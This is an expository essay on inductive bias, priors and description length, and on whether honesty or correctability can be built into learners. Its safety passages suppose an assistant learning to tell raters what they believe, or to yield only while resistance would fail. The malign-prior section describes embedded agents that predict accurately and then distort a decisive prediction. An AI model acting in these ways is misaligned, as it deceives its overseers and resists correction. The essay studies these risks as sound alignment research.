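# Built-in structure in learning systems, and whether safety-relevant priors can be specified compactly

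## Inductive bias, priors and description length

In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one conclusion over another when the data allow both. Every learner, whether a spam filter, a toddler or a network with billions of weights, has some, because it learns from a finite number of examples and must then handle new cases that those examples alone don't settle. Part of this bias exists before the first example arrives. In an artificial network, that part consists of the architecture, the learning rule, the initial weights and the reward or loss function, together called its built-in structure. How much built-in structure a learner needs, and how much a designer or a genome can supply, can be measured in bits. Whether a designer can build in a tendency towards honest or correctable conduct is also a question of amount, measured in the same unit.

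### Why examples never settle the next case

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without biases cannot generalise. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden. A shopper who finds three peaches from a stall ripe and buys a fourth without squeezing it has a bias of this kind, because the three ripe peaches are also consistent with the fourth being hard.

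The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s express this point by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. The learner has to predict which kinds are tasty, which means learning a Boolean function of three inputs. There are 2⁸ = 256 such functions, one for each way of labelling the eight kinds as tasty or not.

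Suppose the learner has tried five kinds and found all five nasty. Three kinds remain, and 2³ = 8 of the 256 functions agree with everything it has tasted. Say it now predicts "nasty" for the remaining three. Its score depends on which of the eight functions is the true one:

| Untried kinds predicted correctly | Functions for which this happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

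If all eight functions are equally likely, the expected score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 1) / 8 = 1.5 out of 3, or one half. A contrary learner that predicts "tasty" three times gets the same table of scores, as does a learner that makes any other three predictions.

The no-free-lunch theorems depend on the assumption that every function is equally likely. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out that, under this assumption, data never change the probability that an untried case has a given label. After a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue, which is not how people reason. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the uniform distribution amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, and that David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, never justified this assumption.

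Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform distribution over target functions as a tool for comparing methods, without claiming that the world follows it. One of his examples is anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation picks the learning method that best predicts data held back from training, while anti-cross-validation picks the one that predicts it worst. Averaged uniformly over all possible target functions, the two perform equally well. Preferring cross-validation therefore relies on an assumption about which functions occur in practice, and according to Wolpert nobody has formalised that assumption.

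A weaker claim survives the dispute and is enough here. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, for any fixed rule leading from data to conclusions, there is some situation in which that rule does badly while another rule does well. This claim does not assume a uniform distribution. Every learner has a bias, and whether that bias is good depends on the learner's situation.

The oatmeal example also shows how much data a bias can save. Picking one function out of 256 takes 8 bits, and each new kind of bowl supplies one bit. A learner that assumes smell alone decides the matter, one way or the other, has only two functions to choose between, so it needs one bowl instead of eight. But if colour matters too, this learner can never find the correct function, however many bowls it tries.

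### Priors as codes

A prior is an inductive bias written as probabilities over hypotheses before the learner sees any data. Before lifting the bonnet of a car that will not start, a mechanic might give a flat battery a probability of 70 per cent, the starter motor 25 and everything else 5. The learner that trusted smell gave 254 of the 256 functions a probability of zero, which is close to the strongest prior possible. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, instead recommends "soft inductive biases", which keep a very flexible set of hypotheses but favour the simpler ones that fit. A network's tendency to settle on functions with short descriptions is called simplicity bias.

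"Short" here refers to description length, which is the number of bits needed to write something down in a stated code. For example, six bits are enough to identify any building on a street of 64. If one building is a hotel that receives half the post, a postman could instead write the hotel as 0 and every other building as 1 followed by its six bits. The hotel then takes one bit and the other buildings take seven, so the address on a letter takes four bits on average instead of six.

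By giving the hotel a short name, the postman assumes that it will come up often, and he has to make every other name longer. The same trade-off applies to any prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one ends. Kraft's inequality states that the sum of 2^−L over all codewords in such a code, where L is the length of each in bits, is at most 1. In the postman's code, the hotel contributes 1/2 and the other 63 houses 1/128 each, about 0.99 in all. Positive numbers that sum to at most 1 can serve as probabilities, so **a code of L bits corresponds to a prior weight of 2^−L.** Conversely, any prior P yields a code with lengths of −log₂ P, rounded up. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this correspondence to treat every measure of complexity as a prior. A hypothesis with a 20-bit description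 has a prior weight of about one in a million, and one that the learner excludes outright has infinite description length.

In any code, at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so no code can describe every hypothesis briefly. But for any one hypothesis, we can choose a code that describes it briefly. A description length is therefore meaningful only relative to a specified code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats this as a real difficulty for the whole approach, since the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a very short one under another.

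### Describing data, and describing one thing given another

Learning from data adds a second length to count, that of the data given the hypothesis. For example, someone recording when the buses came past last week could list every time, or could write "every ten minutes from seven" and add a list of the delays. The second option is a two-part code, which states the hypothesis H and then uses it to describe the data D. The total length is L(H) + L(D|H), and under the minimum description length principle, we choose the H that minimizes this sum.

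One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 bits with roughly four zeros for every one. Copying it out takes 10,000 bits. A two-part code can state the proportion of ones in 14 bits and then use a code suited to that proportion, which uses on average 0.32 bits for each zero and 2.32 for each one. The total is about 7,230 bits. A more complex hypothesis shortens the total only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds in its own description. This is why a high-degree polynomial that passes through every point on a noisy graph gives a longer total description than a simpler curve that misses most of them slightly.

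The most permissive code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print "1" a million times, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. This makes the uniform distribution in the no-free-lunch theorems an odd choice. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, it selects almost exclusively patternless data, whereas the datasets people care about compress well.

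Two facts limit the use of Kolmogorov complexity. Switching from one universal language to another changes the answer by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. For very long objects the constant hardly matters. For an object of a few hundred bits it can swamp everything, which is worth remembering when someone claims that a goal is "simple". Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable: no program can find the shortest program in every case. Any working compressor still gives an upper limit, once the size of the decompressor is included, and researchers make do with that. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), for instance, takes a model's weights, rounds them to a small set of values, runs a standard file compressor over the result and counts the bits in the file. (Weighting every computable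 hypothesis by the length of its shortest program gives a universal prior, which its advocates offer as a bias for all occasions; Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts it.)

Conditional description length, the last of these definitions, matters most for what follows. It is the number of bits needed to describe one thing when another is already available. For example, "same cake, half the sugar" is a complete description only to someone who has the recipe. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains that extra material can lengthen a description by at most a constant, because a program can ignore it. Extra material can also make a description much shorter. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a rule labels each string of bits by its last digit. If the strings are patternless, the list of labels is patternless too and has no short description by itself, but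 a program of a few characters can produce the labels from the strings.

A description length excludes whatever the calculation treats as already available, which is easy to overlook. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure what a network has learned by imagining a sender who transmits the training labels to a receiver. Both parties start with the unlabelled inputs, the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure, so none of these count toward the length. The result measures what training added and leaves out the built-in structure entirely. Similarly, a description that assumes a pretrained model (a network already trained on a large general body of data but not yet adapted to particular tasks or conduct) leaves out the information needed to specify that model's concepts.

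### What a short description buys

Suppose a learner finds a hypothesis h that fits all n of its examples. How far should anyone trust it on new cases? If the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases, and if the code was in place before the data came in, then with probability at least 1 − d:

error(h) ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n

This is the Occam bound, and its proof is short. A hypothesis that is wrong on a fraction p of cases gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). If p is above the right-hand side of the bound, that probability is at most d × 2^−L(h). The probability that any such hypothesis gets all n examples right is at most the sum of these terms over every hypothesis the code can describe. By Kraft's inequality the weights 2^−L(h) sum to at most 1, so this probability is at most d.

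With d = 0.01, a hypothesis of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the bound is (693.1 + 4.6) / 100,000, or about 0.7 per cent. Almost all of it comes from the description length. Reducing d, the allowed chance of failure, to one in a million would raise the bound only as much as adding 13 bits to the hypothesis. But a hypothesis of a million bits with the same data gives a bound of 6.9, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, or roughly one and a half bits per example.

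The bound can still be informative for modern systems, even though a million bits is only 125 kilobytes, which is tiny for a neural network. It depends on the shortest description anyone can exhibit, and that length need not grow with the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (2026) shows this for language models with a related bound on prediction loss. With training data held at two billion tokens, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters.

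The code must be fixed before the learner sees the data. Otherwise the learner could choose a hypothesis that fits the data, assign it a one-bit code and claim an unjustifiably tight guarantee. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this kind of bound to AI research agents, with the set of permissible descriptions fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. Hypotheses that make some training errors also have a guarantee, but a looser one. In the version that Goldblum and colleagues use, the gap between training error and true error is at most the square root of (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n, which is 5.9 percentage points for the 1,000-bit hypothesis.

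None of this shows that simple hypotheses tend to be true. The bound holds for every code, including badly chosen ones, but under such a code no hypothesis with a short description will fit the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes the corresponding point about priors, that the guarantee is tight when a hypothesis with high prior weight fits the data. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, draws a similarly modest conclusion about classes of hypotheses. A simpler class gives a better guarantee of finding a hypothesis close to the best in that class, but even the best may be poor, and only prior knowledge can help with that.

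### Safety-relevant priors

A safety-relevant prior is a built-in preference that makes a learner more likely to become honest, correctable or considerate of human interests when its training data do not determine whether it will.

The rule a system learns may differ from the one its developers intended, and honesty is an obvious example. Developers might train an assistant on questions whose answers human raters can check, and reward the answers the raters approve. If the true answer is always the one the rater will believe, "say what is true" and "say what the rater will believe" fit the data equally well. The two rules give different answers only on questions that no rater can check. The same problem arises with correction. If an assistant gives way every time an operator stops it, but never has the means to resist during training, its record fits both "give way" and "give way as long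 as resistance would fail". More examples of the same sort would not help in either case. Nor would the Occam bound, because it covers only new cases from the same source as the old ones.

Yang, Li and colleagues deliberately created this kind of ambiguity in a much simpler setting. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, and arranged the training data so that a number deep in the written working always equalled the final answer. A network that read the whole working scored 100 per cent on fresh examples of the same kind. When the researchers broke the coincidence, its accuracy fell to 7.0 per cent, and in 92.7 per cent of cases it output the number from the working. Another network, also with six layers and trained on the same underlying expressions, saw only the subproblem it was currently solving, and it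 still scored 87.3 per cent when the coincidence was broken.

A built-in limit on what the network could read determined an outcome that the data alone did not. The result is clean, but the researchers could hide the distracting information because they knew in advance what it was, and nobody has a comparable list of distractions for honesty.

That difficulty leads to a general argument against safety-relevant priors. The following is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one author:

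1. Built-in bias settles what the training data leave open.
2. Only a few bits can go into a learner before it learns: a genome lacks the room, and a designer does not know what to write.
3. Safe conduct takes many bits to describe, or refers to concepts, such as another person's interests, that do not exist in the learner before it learns.
4. So nobody can build safety-relevant priors in beforehand.

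Step 1 is the weak form of the no-free-lunch result and is hard to dispute. The conclusion follows only if the bit counts in steps 2 and 3 use the same code. "Be honest" might need an enormous program on a bare computer but a few kilobytes, or much less, in a pretrained model that already has the concept. That would weaken the argument considerably, but it would not fully establish the optimist's case, because a short description earns a prior weight of 2^−L under the code it was written in, and training may favour hypotheses according to a quite different code.

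## Whether a universal prior removes the need for built-in structure

Every code makes some hypotheses short by making others long, so the choice of code seems to need a justification. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed avoiding this problem by using a programming language as the code. Every hypothesis a computer can represent then gets some weight, and the learner adjusts the weights to fit the data. If this worked, a learner would need only a general preference for short programs, with no structure suited to its particular world.

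### Predicting with every program at once

Take a universal computer that reads a program and prints a sequence of bits. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit in four steps:

1. List every program the computer can run.
2. Give a program of L bits the weight 2^−L, which is the chance of typing it by tossing a coin for each bit.
3. Compare each program's output with the data so far, and discard the programs that disagree.
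4. Predict a 1 with probability equal to the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs printing 1 next.

A program may also output probabilities. Data rarely rule out such a program, so step 3 instead multiplies its weight by the probability it assigned to each observed bit.

Now suppose the data come from a computable source m, meaning that some program can calculate the true probability of each next bit, and let K(m) be the length of the shortest such program. Write e₁, e₂ and so on for the gap at each step between the predicted and the true probability of a 1. Then the expected total satisfies

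E[e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(m)

The sum is finite even though it runs over an infinite sequence. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 347, so a gap of 0.5 or more can occur at most about 1,386 times on average. After that, the predictions are close to the best possible. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya et al., 2024) gives the example of a fluid-dynamics simulation that prints data forever. Its program has a fixed length, so the bound stays the same however much it prints.

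The proof has two steps. First, the mixture of all programs contains m with weight 2^−K(m), so it gives any sequence at least 2^−K(m) times the probability that m gives it. The mixture's total log loss (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the outcomes) therefore exceeds m's by at most K(m) bits. Second, by a standard inequality, a gap of e between their predictions adds at least 2e²/ln 2 bits of expected log loss. Sterkenburg shows that the first step holds for every sequence, whatever produced it, and against every predictor in the mixture.

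This guarantee holds even though the method has no built-in knowledge of its subject. But the bound limits the total error, not when the errors happen, and nobody can calculate K(m) to find out how much error remains. Nobody can run the method either, because no procedure can decide in general which programs will ever print another bit.

### How much the choice of computer matters

The weights depend on the computer. The invariance theorem is the exact form of the earlier point that a change of language costs at most a constant: for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

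|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Because weights are powers of two, a difference of c bits in length changes the weight by a factor of 2^c, which is about 10³⁰ when c = 100.

A toy example shows how this can affect a prediction. A café has been open on each of its first five days. In language A, the rule "open every day" takes 3 bits and the rule "open for five days, then closed for good" takes 12. Language B encodes the second rule as the single bit 0. Every program from A still works in B with a 1 added in front, so B can do everything A can with programs at most one bit longer.

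| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "open every day" | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Weight of "open five days, then closed" | 1/4,096 | 1/2 |
| Probability of opening on day six, counting only these rules | 99.8% | 11% |

If the café opens on day six, the odd rule is refuted and the two languages agree from then on. But the designer of B could have picked a rule that closes the café on day 5,000, and thousands of days of data would not have refuted it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites the general result that, for sequences of any fixed length, a suitable choice of computer can make the universal prior match any distribution.

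Sterkenburg explains why the invariance theorem is less reassuring than it looks. Under the theorem, the shortest description lengths that two universal computers assign to a sequence differ by at most a constant. That constant becomes negligible only if the two computers are fixed first and the sequence then grows. If the sequence is fixed first, the computers can be chosen to make the difference as large as you like. A learner that has to decide now, with the data it already has, is in the second situation.

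The constant matters even more when the data never distinguish between the hypotheses. In the earlier example, "say what is true" and "say what the rater will believe" gave the same answers throughout training, so the ratio of their weights stays where the prior set it, however many examples there are. Under a universal prior, the rule with more weight would simply be the one that is shorter to write on the chosen computer.

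### Simplicity relative to what

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argued in 2023 that real datasets and machine-learning models share a bias towards low complexity, which lets a single class of models generalise across many domains and amounts of data. On this optimistic view, a general preference for simplicity is nearly all the bias a learner needs.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the observation but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why anyone should expect the pattern to continue. Past success alone does not justify that expectation, because the no-free-lunch count applies to evolution too. They imagine creatures that each carry a fixed function from 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs. Each day brings a new input, and a creature survives only if its output equals the input. If every function was equally common in the original population, each creature that survives three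 days has a 1 in 19 chance of surviving the fourth, no better than its ancestors had.

The same counting argument applies to learning how to learn. If every possible sequence of problems is equally likely, a long record of problems with simple solutions tells you nothing about the next problem. Some bias must therefore come from a source other than data. For life on Earth, Ebtekar and colleagues trace this bias to chemistry. In their account, molecules form small computing circuits more readily than large ones, so the first population was not uniform.

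Their own proposal replaces simplicity with accessibility. A string is accessible if a short pointer leads to it. To produce the text of *Hamlet*, a bare computer needs the whole play, perhaps compressed; a computer with an internet connection needs one download command; a reader who knows the play by heart needs only its title. They therefore give the universal computer an extra tape, q, holding everything the learner already has, and weight programs by their length given that tape. This is conditional description length turned into a prior. Their main theorem compares the resulting predictor with any rival p on any data x:

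loss(universal predictor with q) − loss(p) ≤ I_q(p : x) + constant

Here I_q(p : x) is the number of bits of information about x that the rival's code contains and q does not. A rival can win by a wide margin only if its code already contains such information, and a second theorem shows that no short program can create it.

The theorem is good, but it is about how best to use built-in structure. The engineer decides what goes on the tape, and a tape holding a compiler, a library and a pretrained model contains an enormous amount of structure. Programs that use the concepts on the tape can be short only because the tape already defines them. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that classical Solomonoff induction, which starts with an empty tape, can do far worse than a specialised method that exploits background knowledge.

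Sterkenburg argues the opposite, and his strongest evidence is an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence. But the sequence is computable, because the predictor is, and a program that simply repeats the construction predicts it perfectly. So no computable predictor can succeed on every computable pattern, and every learner anyone can build has restrictive assumptions.

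Sterkenburg thinks that advising a learner to approximate Solomonoff induction is close to empty, since any computable method counts as an approximation on some suitably chosen computer. He also doubts that simplicity contributes anything to Solomonoff induction. The proof of the error bound requires every computable source to have some positive weight, but the weights do not have to follow program length, and one can define the same class of universal priors without mentioning length.

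The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ebtekar and colleagues grant that any prior can be read as a simplicity bias, given the correspondence between priors and codes. The two sides still disagree about whether the ideal helps anyone understand real systems. Grau-Moya and colleagues provide some evidence that it might. They trained a neural network on the output of random programs with a time limit, so that it would learn to approximate Solomonoff induction. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that no training data fully determine behaviour on new inputs, so the strong performance of such networks must come partly from biases they had before training. Sterkenburg therefore seems to have the stronger position on the practical question, because somebody still has to find out what a given learner prefers.

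### Agents inside short programs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that a universal prior's predictions might not be safe to act on, even if we had unlimited computing power to run it, because some of the short programs could contain agents with reasons to distort the predictions. People usually call this the malign prior argument.

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, introduces it with a joke programming language, python^10, in which the programmer must type every letter ten times. Almost every program is shortest if it uses one expensive command to start ordinary Python and then does everything there. Any safety feature of python^10 that Python lacks is now useless, because the shortest programs bypass it. A short route to a prediction may likewise run through something nobody intended. The full argument needs four premises:

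1. Short programs can contain whole worlds. The prior charges for length and nothing for running time. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, take between 6 and 96 bytes depending on the language. Xu guesses that a world in which intelligent life eventually appears might take 10 to 1,000 bytes.
2. Some inhabitants of such worlds would care about what happens in other worlds, and would realise that whatever their world prints contributes to the universal prior.
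3. They could work out where somebody is using the prior for an important decision, print accurate predictions up to that moment, and then print whatever suits them.
4. Their program would be about as short as the best honest one, so it would hold a real share of the weight at that moment.

A possible objection to premise 3 is that a program that predicts well and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the cheating adds no bits, because the inhabitants come up with the plan themselves rather than it being written into the program.

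Premise 4 carries most of the argument. Wei Dai's comparison, which Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes, sets out the bill for each side when both worlds have the same physics:

- **Honest program:** laws of physics + starting conditions of our world + location of the observer within it.
- **Program with simulators:** laws of physics + starting conditions of their world + location of their simulation of us.

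Neither total is obviously smaller. The simulators' technology adds nothing to their total, since it develops from the starting conditions. They may also need fewer bits to specify a location. The honest program has to single out one camera from every star, rock and dust cloud whose state it could have printed, whereas simulators would consider only observers who make decisions. Xu roughly estimates this difference at 30 to 40 bits, because the simulators can ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion choices of reference computer, and all but one in a thousand decisions. These numbers are guesses, as he says, and the conclusion is quite sensitive to them.

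A program that prints a false bit loses its weight, but the error bound doesn't resolve these problems because it limits only the total error. Xu estimates that the observations behind an important decision would hold at least a million bytes of information. If K(m) is about that size, the bound allows a total squared error of about 2.8 million, and one confident wrong prediction at the worst moment adds at most 1. The bound also assumes a computable source, and a world that reacts to the output of an uncomputable predictor need not be computable.

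The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, makes a more damaging objection, aimed at premise 3. The agents could influence the universal prior, but they live inside a computer program, so they cannot calculate it or simulate anybody who uses it. They can simulate a civilisation that uses a practical substitute, but such a substitute would favour fast programs. Their own program is extremely slow because it has to run a universe first, so they cannot influence the substitute. A commenter replied that understanding a system well enough to manipulate it can require much less than copying it. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess whom the officials will trust without building a second government. This reply is reasonable, but nobody has shown that such a shortcut exists here.

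Wyeth, who had dismissed the argument that the universal prior is malign, now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff induction treats its observations as arriving from outside the world, so it assigns a low probability to running inside a robot, and a hypothesis that explains why it is running there gains an undeserved advantage. He still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", because the simulators' world would have to be simple, evolve life fairly early, have spare computing power and contain agents who want to use it for these simulations.

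Limits on computation change the argument more than any of these replies. One version, the speed prior, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which is only about 100 bits for a program that runs for 10³⁰ steps. A hard limit on running time is stricter. It excludes both the simulated worlds and exact simulation of our own, so the hypotheses that remain are approximations and shortcuts. A weaker form of the guarantee survives. As a commenter under Wyeth's post notes, induction over all programs within fixed limits on length and time still loses at most about K(p) bits to any program p within those limits.

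Even then, one of the short, fast programs might be a learner with its own goal. Xu reports an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that a preference for speed does not rule this out, because a fast program can search for a slower one and then run it. That version does not require another universe, and Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise holds that Solomonoff induction is not essential to Christiano's reasoning. Christiano has made roughly the same case about the prior implicit in neural networks, where the outcome depends on which functions those networks favour.

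## What neural networks prefer before they see data

Researchers can measure which functions a neural network favours before training, at least when the network is small. They set its weights at random, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. The share of draws that produce a given function estimates that function's prior probability, which depends on both the architecture and how the weights are drawn.

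A single artificial neuron shows where such a preference can come from. A neuron that has one yes-or-no input x, and outputs 1 if wx + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, or invert it. If w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the output at x = 0 depends only on the sign of b. Changing x to 1 alters the output only if w has the opposite sign to b (half of all draws) and is larger in size (half of those). The output is therefore the same for both inputs in three quarters of draws. The two constant functions have a probability of 3/8 each and the other two have 1/8 each, even though nobody designed in a preference for constants.

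### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew up to ten billion random sets of weights for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Some functions came up many times, whereas if all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(88.7r), or about 1.1 per cent for the most common one.

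A code based on this prior would use about 6.5 bits for the most common function, about 26 for the millionth most common, and about 134 for the rarest, whereas a uniform prior would need 128 bits for every function. The 134-bit figure and the researchers' estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude are both extrapolations, because ten billion draws can reveal only about the first ten orders of magnitude.

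To check whether the common functions were also the simple ones, they needed a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. They wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, listing its outputs for all the inputs in numerical order, and applied a measure from the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. The algorithm reads along the string and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. The string 010101… breaks into three words: 0, 1, and the rest, which only repeats earlier material. An irregular string breaks into many more. They estimated complexity by averaging the number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiplying by log₂ 128 = 7.

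Every function that came up often had low complexity, and the probabilities stayed below a limit that falls exponentially:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. Other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave a similar pattern. A larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs also showed a similar pattern.

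A function that appears often in randomly initialized networks must have a short description. Any prior yields a code that gives more probable functions shorter descriptions, and anyone can reconstruct the code for this prior from a short description of the architecture and of how the weights are drawn. A function with a short description can still be rare, though, if the network has no easy way to compute it.

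*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives a more mechanical explanation. To compute a particular function, the weights must satisfy a set of conditions. Complex functions typically require more conditions, and each extra condition shrinks the region of weights that works. For a single neuron with seven inputs, among functions that output 1 equally often, drawing the weights uniformly produced a weaker bias towards simple functions than drawing them from a bell curve.

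### Weakening the preference

Networks that favour simple functions also predict well, but some other property of the network could be responsible. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tests this by altering the network's preference for simple functions. The method is to change the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's summed input into its output.

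Valle Pérez and colleagues used the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, the scale of the random weights hardly matters, because larger weights mostly rescale the output, and a yes-or-no answer depends only on the output's sign. Mingard and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. With tanh and large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs often get unrelated answers.

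They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions (2⁶⁴) fit the training data, and a learner that picked among them uniformly did no better than chance. Networks that started with weights of scale 1 predicted simple targets well. Networks that started at scale 8 did much worse on the same targets, though they also fitted the training data perfectly. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

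Surprisingly, the networks with large weights still strongly favour simplicity. Their simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This is not enough, because complex functions are so numerous: the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to

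2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

With α = 1, the two factors cancel, and a randomly drawn function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With α = 0.9, functions of complexity 150 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 50. The networks with small weights were close to α = 1. So "prefers simple functions" is too vague to predict anything, and we need to know the strength of the preference fairly exactly.

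Training could override this prior, but in these small networks it mostly did not. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by a measure of how well the best functions at that level fit the data, and the product closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier compared training with random draws restricted to functions that fit the data perfectly. The two agreed closely under one assumed scale for the random weights and much less well under another.

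The same pattern appeared when Mingard and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Larger initial weights and more layers made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate. But these were plain classifiers, and nobody can list the functions that a large language model might compute. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, suggests that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training algorithm adds. Large models probably also start with a preference for simplicity, but these experiments cannot show which of two fairly simple rules such a model would learn.

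### What an architecture assumes

The networks described so far connect every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, these networks would learn just as well. Other architectures build in assumptions about how the parts of an input relate to each other.

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across an image. This assumes that useful patterns are local and mean the same thing wherever they appear. The assumption works well for photographs, since a cat's ear is still an ear in any corner of the image, but less well for printed forms, where a tick in one box may mean "yes" and an identical tick in another may mean "no".

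A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, using the same weights at each step to update a memory of fixed size. This design builds in the assumptions that the same rule applies at every step and that the memory can hold whatever matters from the past. Someone adding up a shopping bill similarly keeps only a running total, which is enough to pay the bill but not to recover the price of the third item.

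Attention, the main component of a transformer, assumes much less about where relevant information lies. At each position, the network scores other positions by their content and averages the information from them, weighted by score. It can therefore link the word "it" to the word it refers to, whether that word is three words back or three pages back. The network computes the scores with the same learned weights at every position. Attention by itself ignores word order, so designers have to supply position information separately.

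All three architectures reuse weights, and a count for one convolutional layer shows how much this shortens a description. A 32 × 32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the first layer produces 256 values at each of the 1,024 pixel positions, for a total of 262,144 outputs.

| Design of the layer | Weights | Size at 16 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Every output reads the whole image | 805,306,368 | 1.6 GB |
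| Every output reads a 3 × 3 patch, with its own weights | 7,077,888 | 14 MB |
| Every output reads a 3 × 3 patch, with the same filters everywhere | 6,912 | 14 kB |

A patch holds 27 numbers, counting the three colours, so locality cuts the number of weights by a factor of 114. Reusing the filters at every position cuts it by a further factor of 1,024. The first design can compute everything the third can, but randomly drawn weights would practically never produce the same filters at all 1,024 positions. The third row leaves out the instruction to reuse the filters, which takes only a line or so of code. A very short program can therefore state an assumption that would take a great deal of information to specify through the weights.

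In-distribution tests can hide the difference that such assumptions make. Yang, Li and colleagues trained two transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, one with access to the whole written working and the other only to the current subproblem. They prove that a full-view transformer can imitate a restricted one with at most a constant factor more parameters, so by the Occam bound the restricted view offers little advantage on new cases of the same kind. After training on workings of up to 595 tokens, both answered more than 99 per cent of new expressions in that range correctly. On workings one and a half to two times as long, the full-view transformer scored 14.2 per cent and the restricted one 99.6 per cent. The restricted transformer's score fell to 76.4 per cent on workings more than five times as long, where some subproblems were longer than any in its training data.

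### Measuring what a trained network has learned

Prequential coding measures a trained network's description length from the course of its training, without counting its weights. It repeats three steps:

1. The network assigns a probability to each possible label for the next example.
2. The true label adds −log₂ of its assigned probability to the total.
3. The network trains on that label too, and moves on to the next example.

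In practice, researchers retrain the network after each block of examples, because doing so after every label would take too long. A sender could use this code to transmit the labels without sending any weights. Once the receiver has the labels, running the same training procedure produces the same network, so the total code length covers both the labels and the network.

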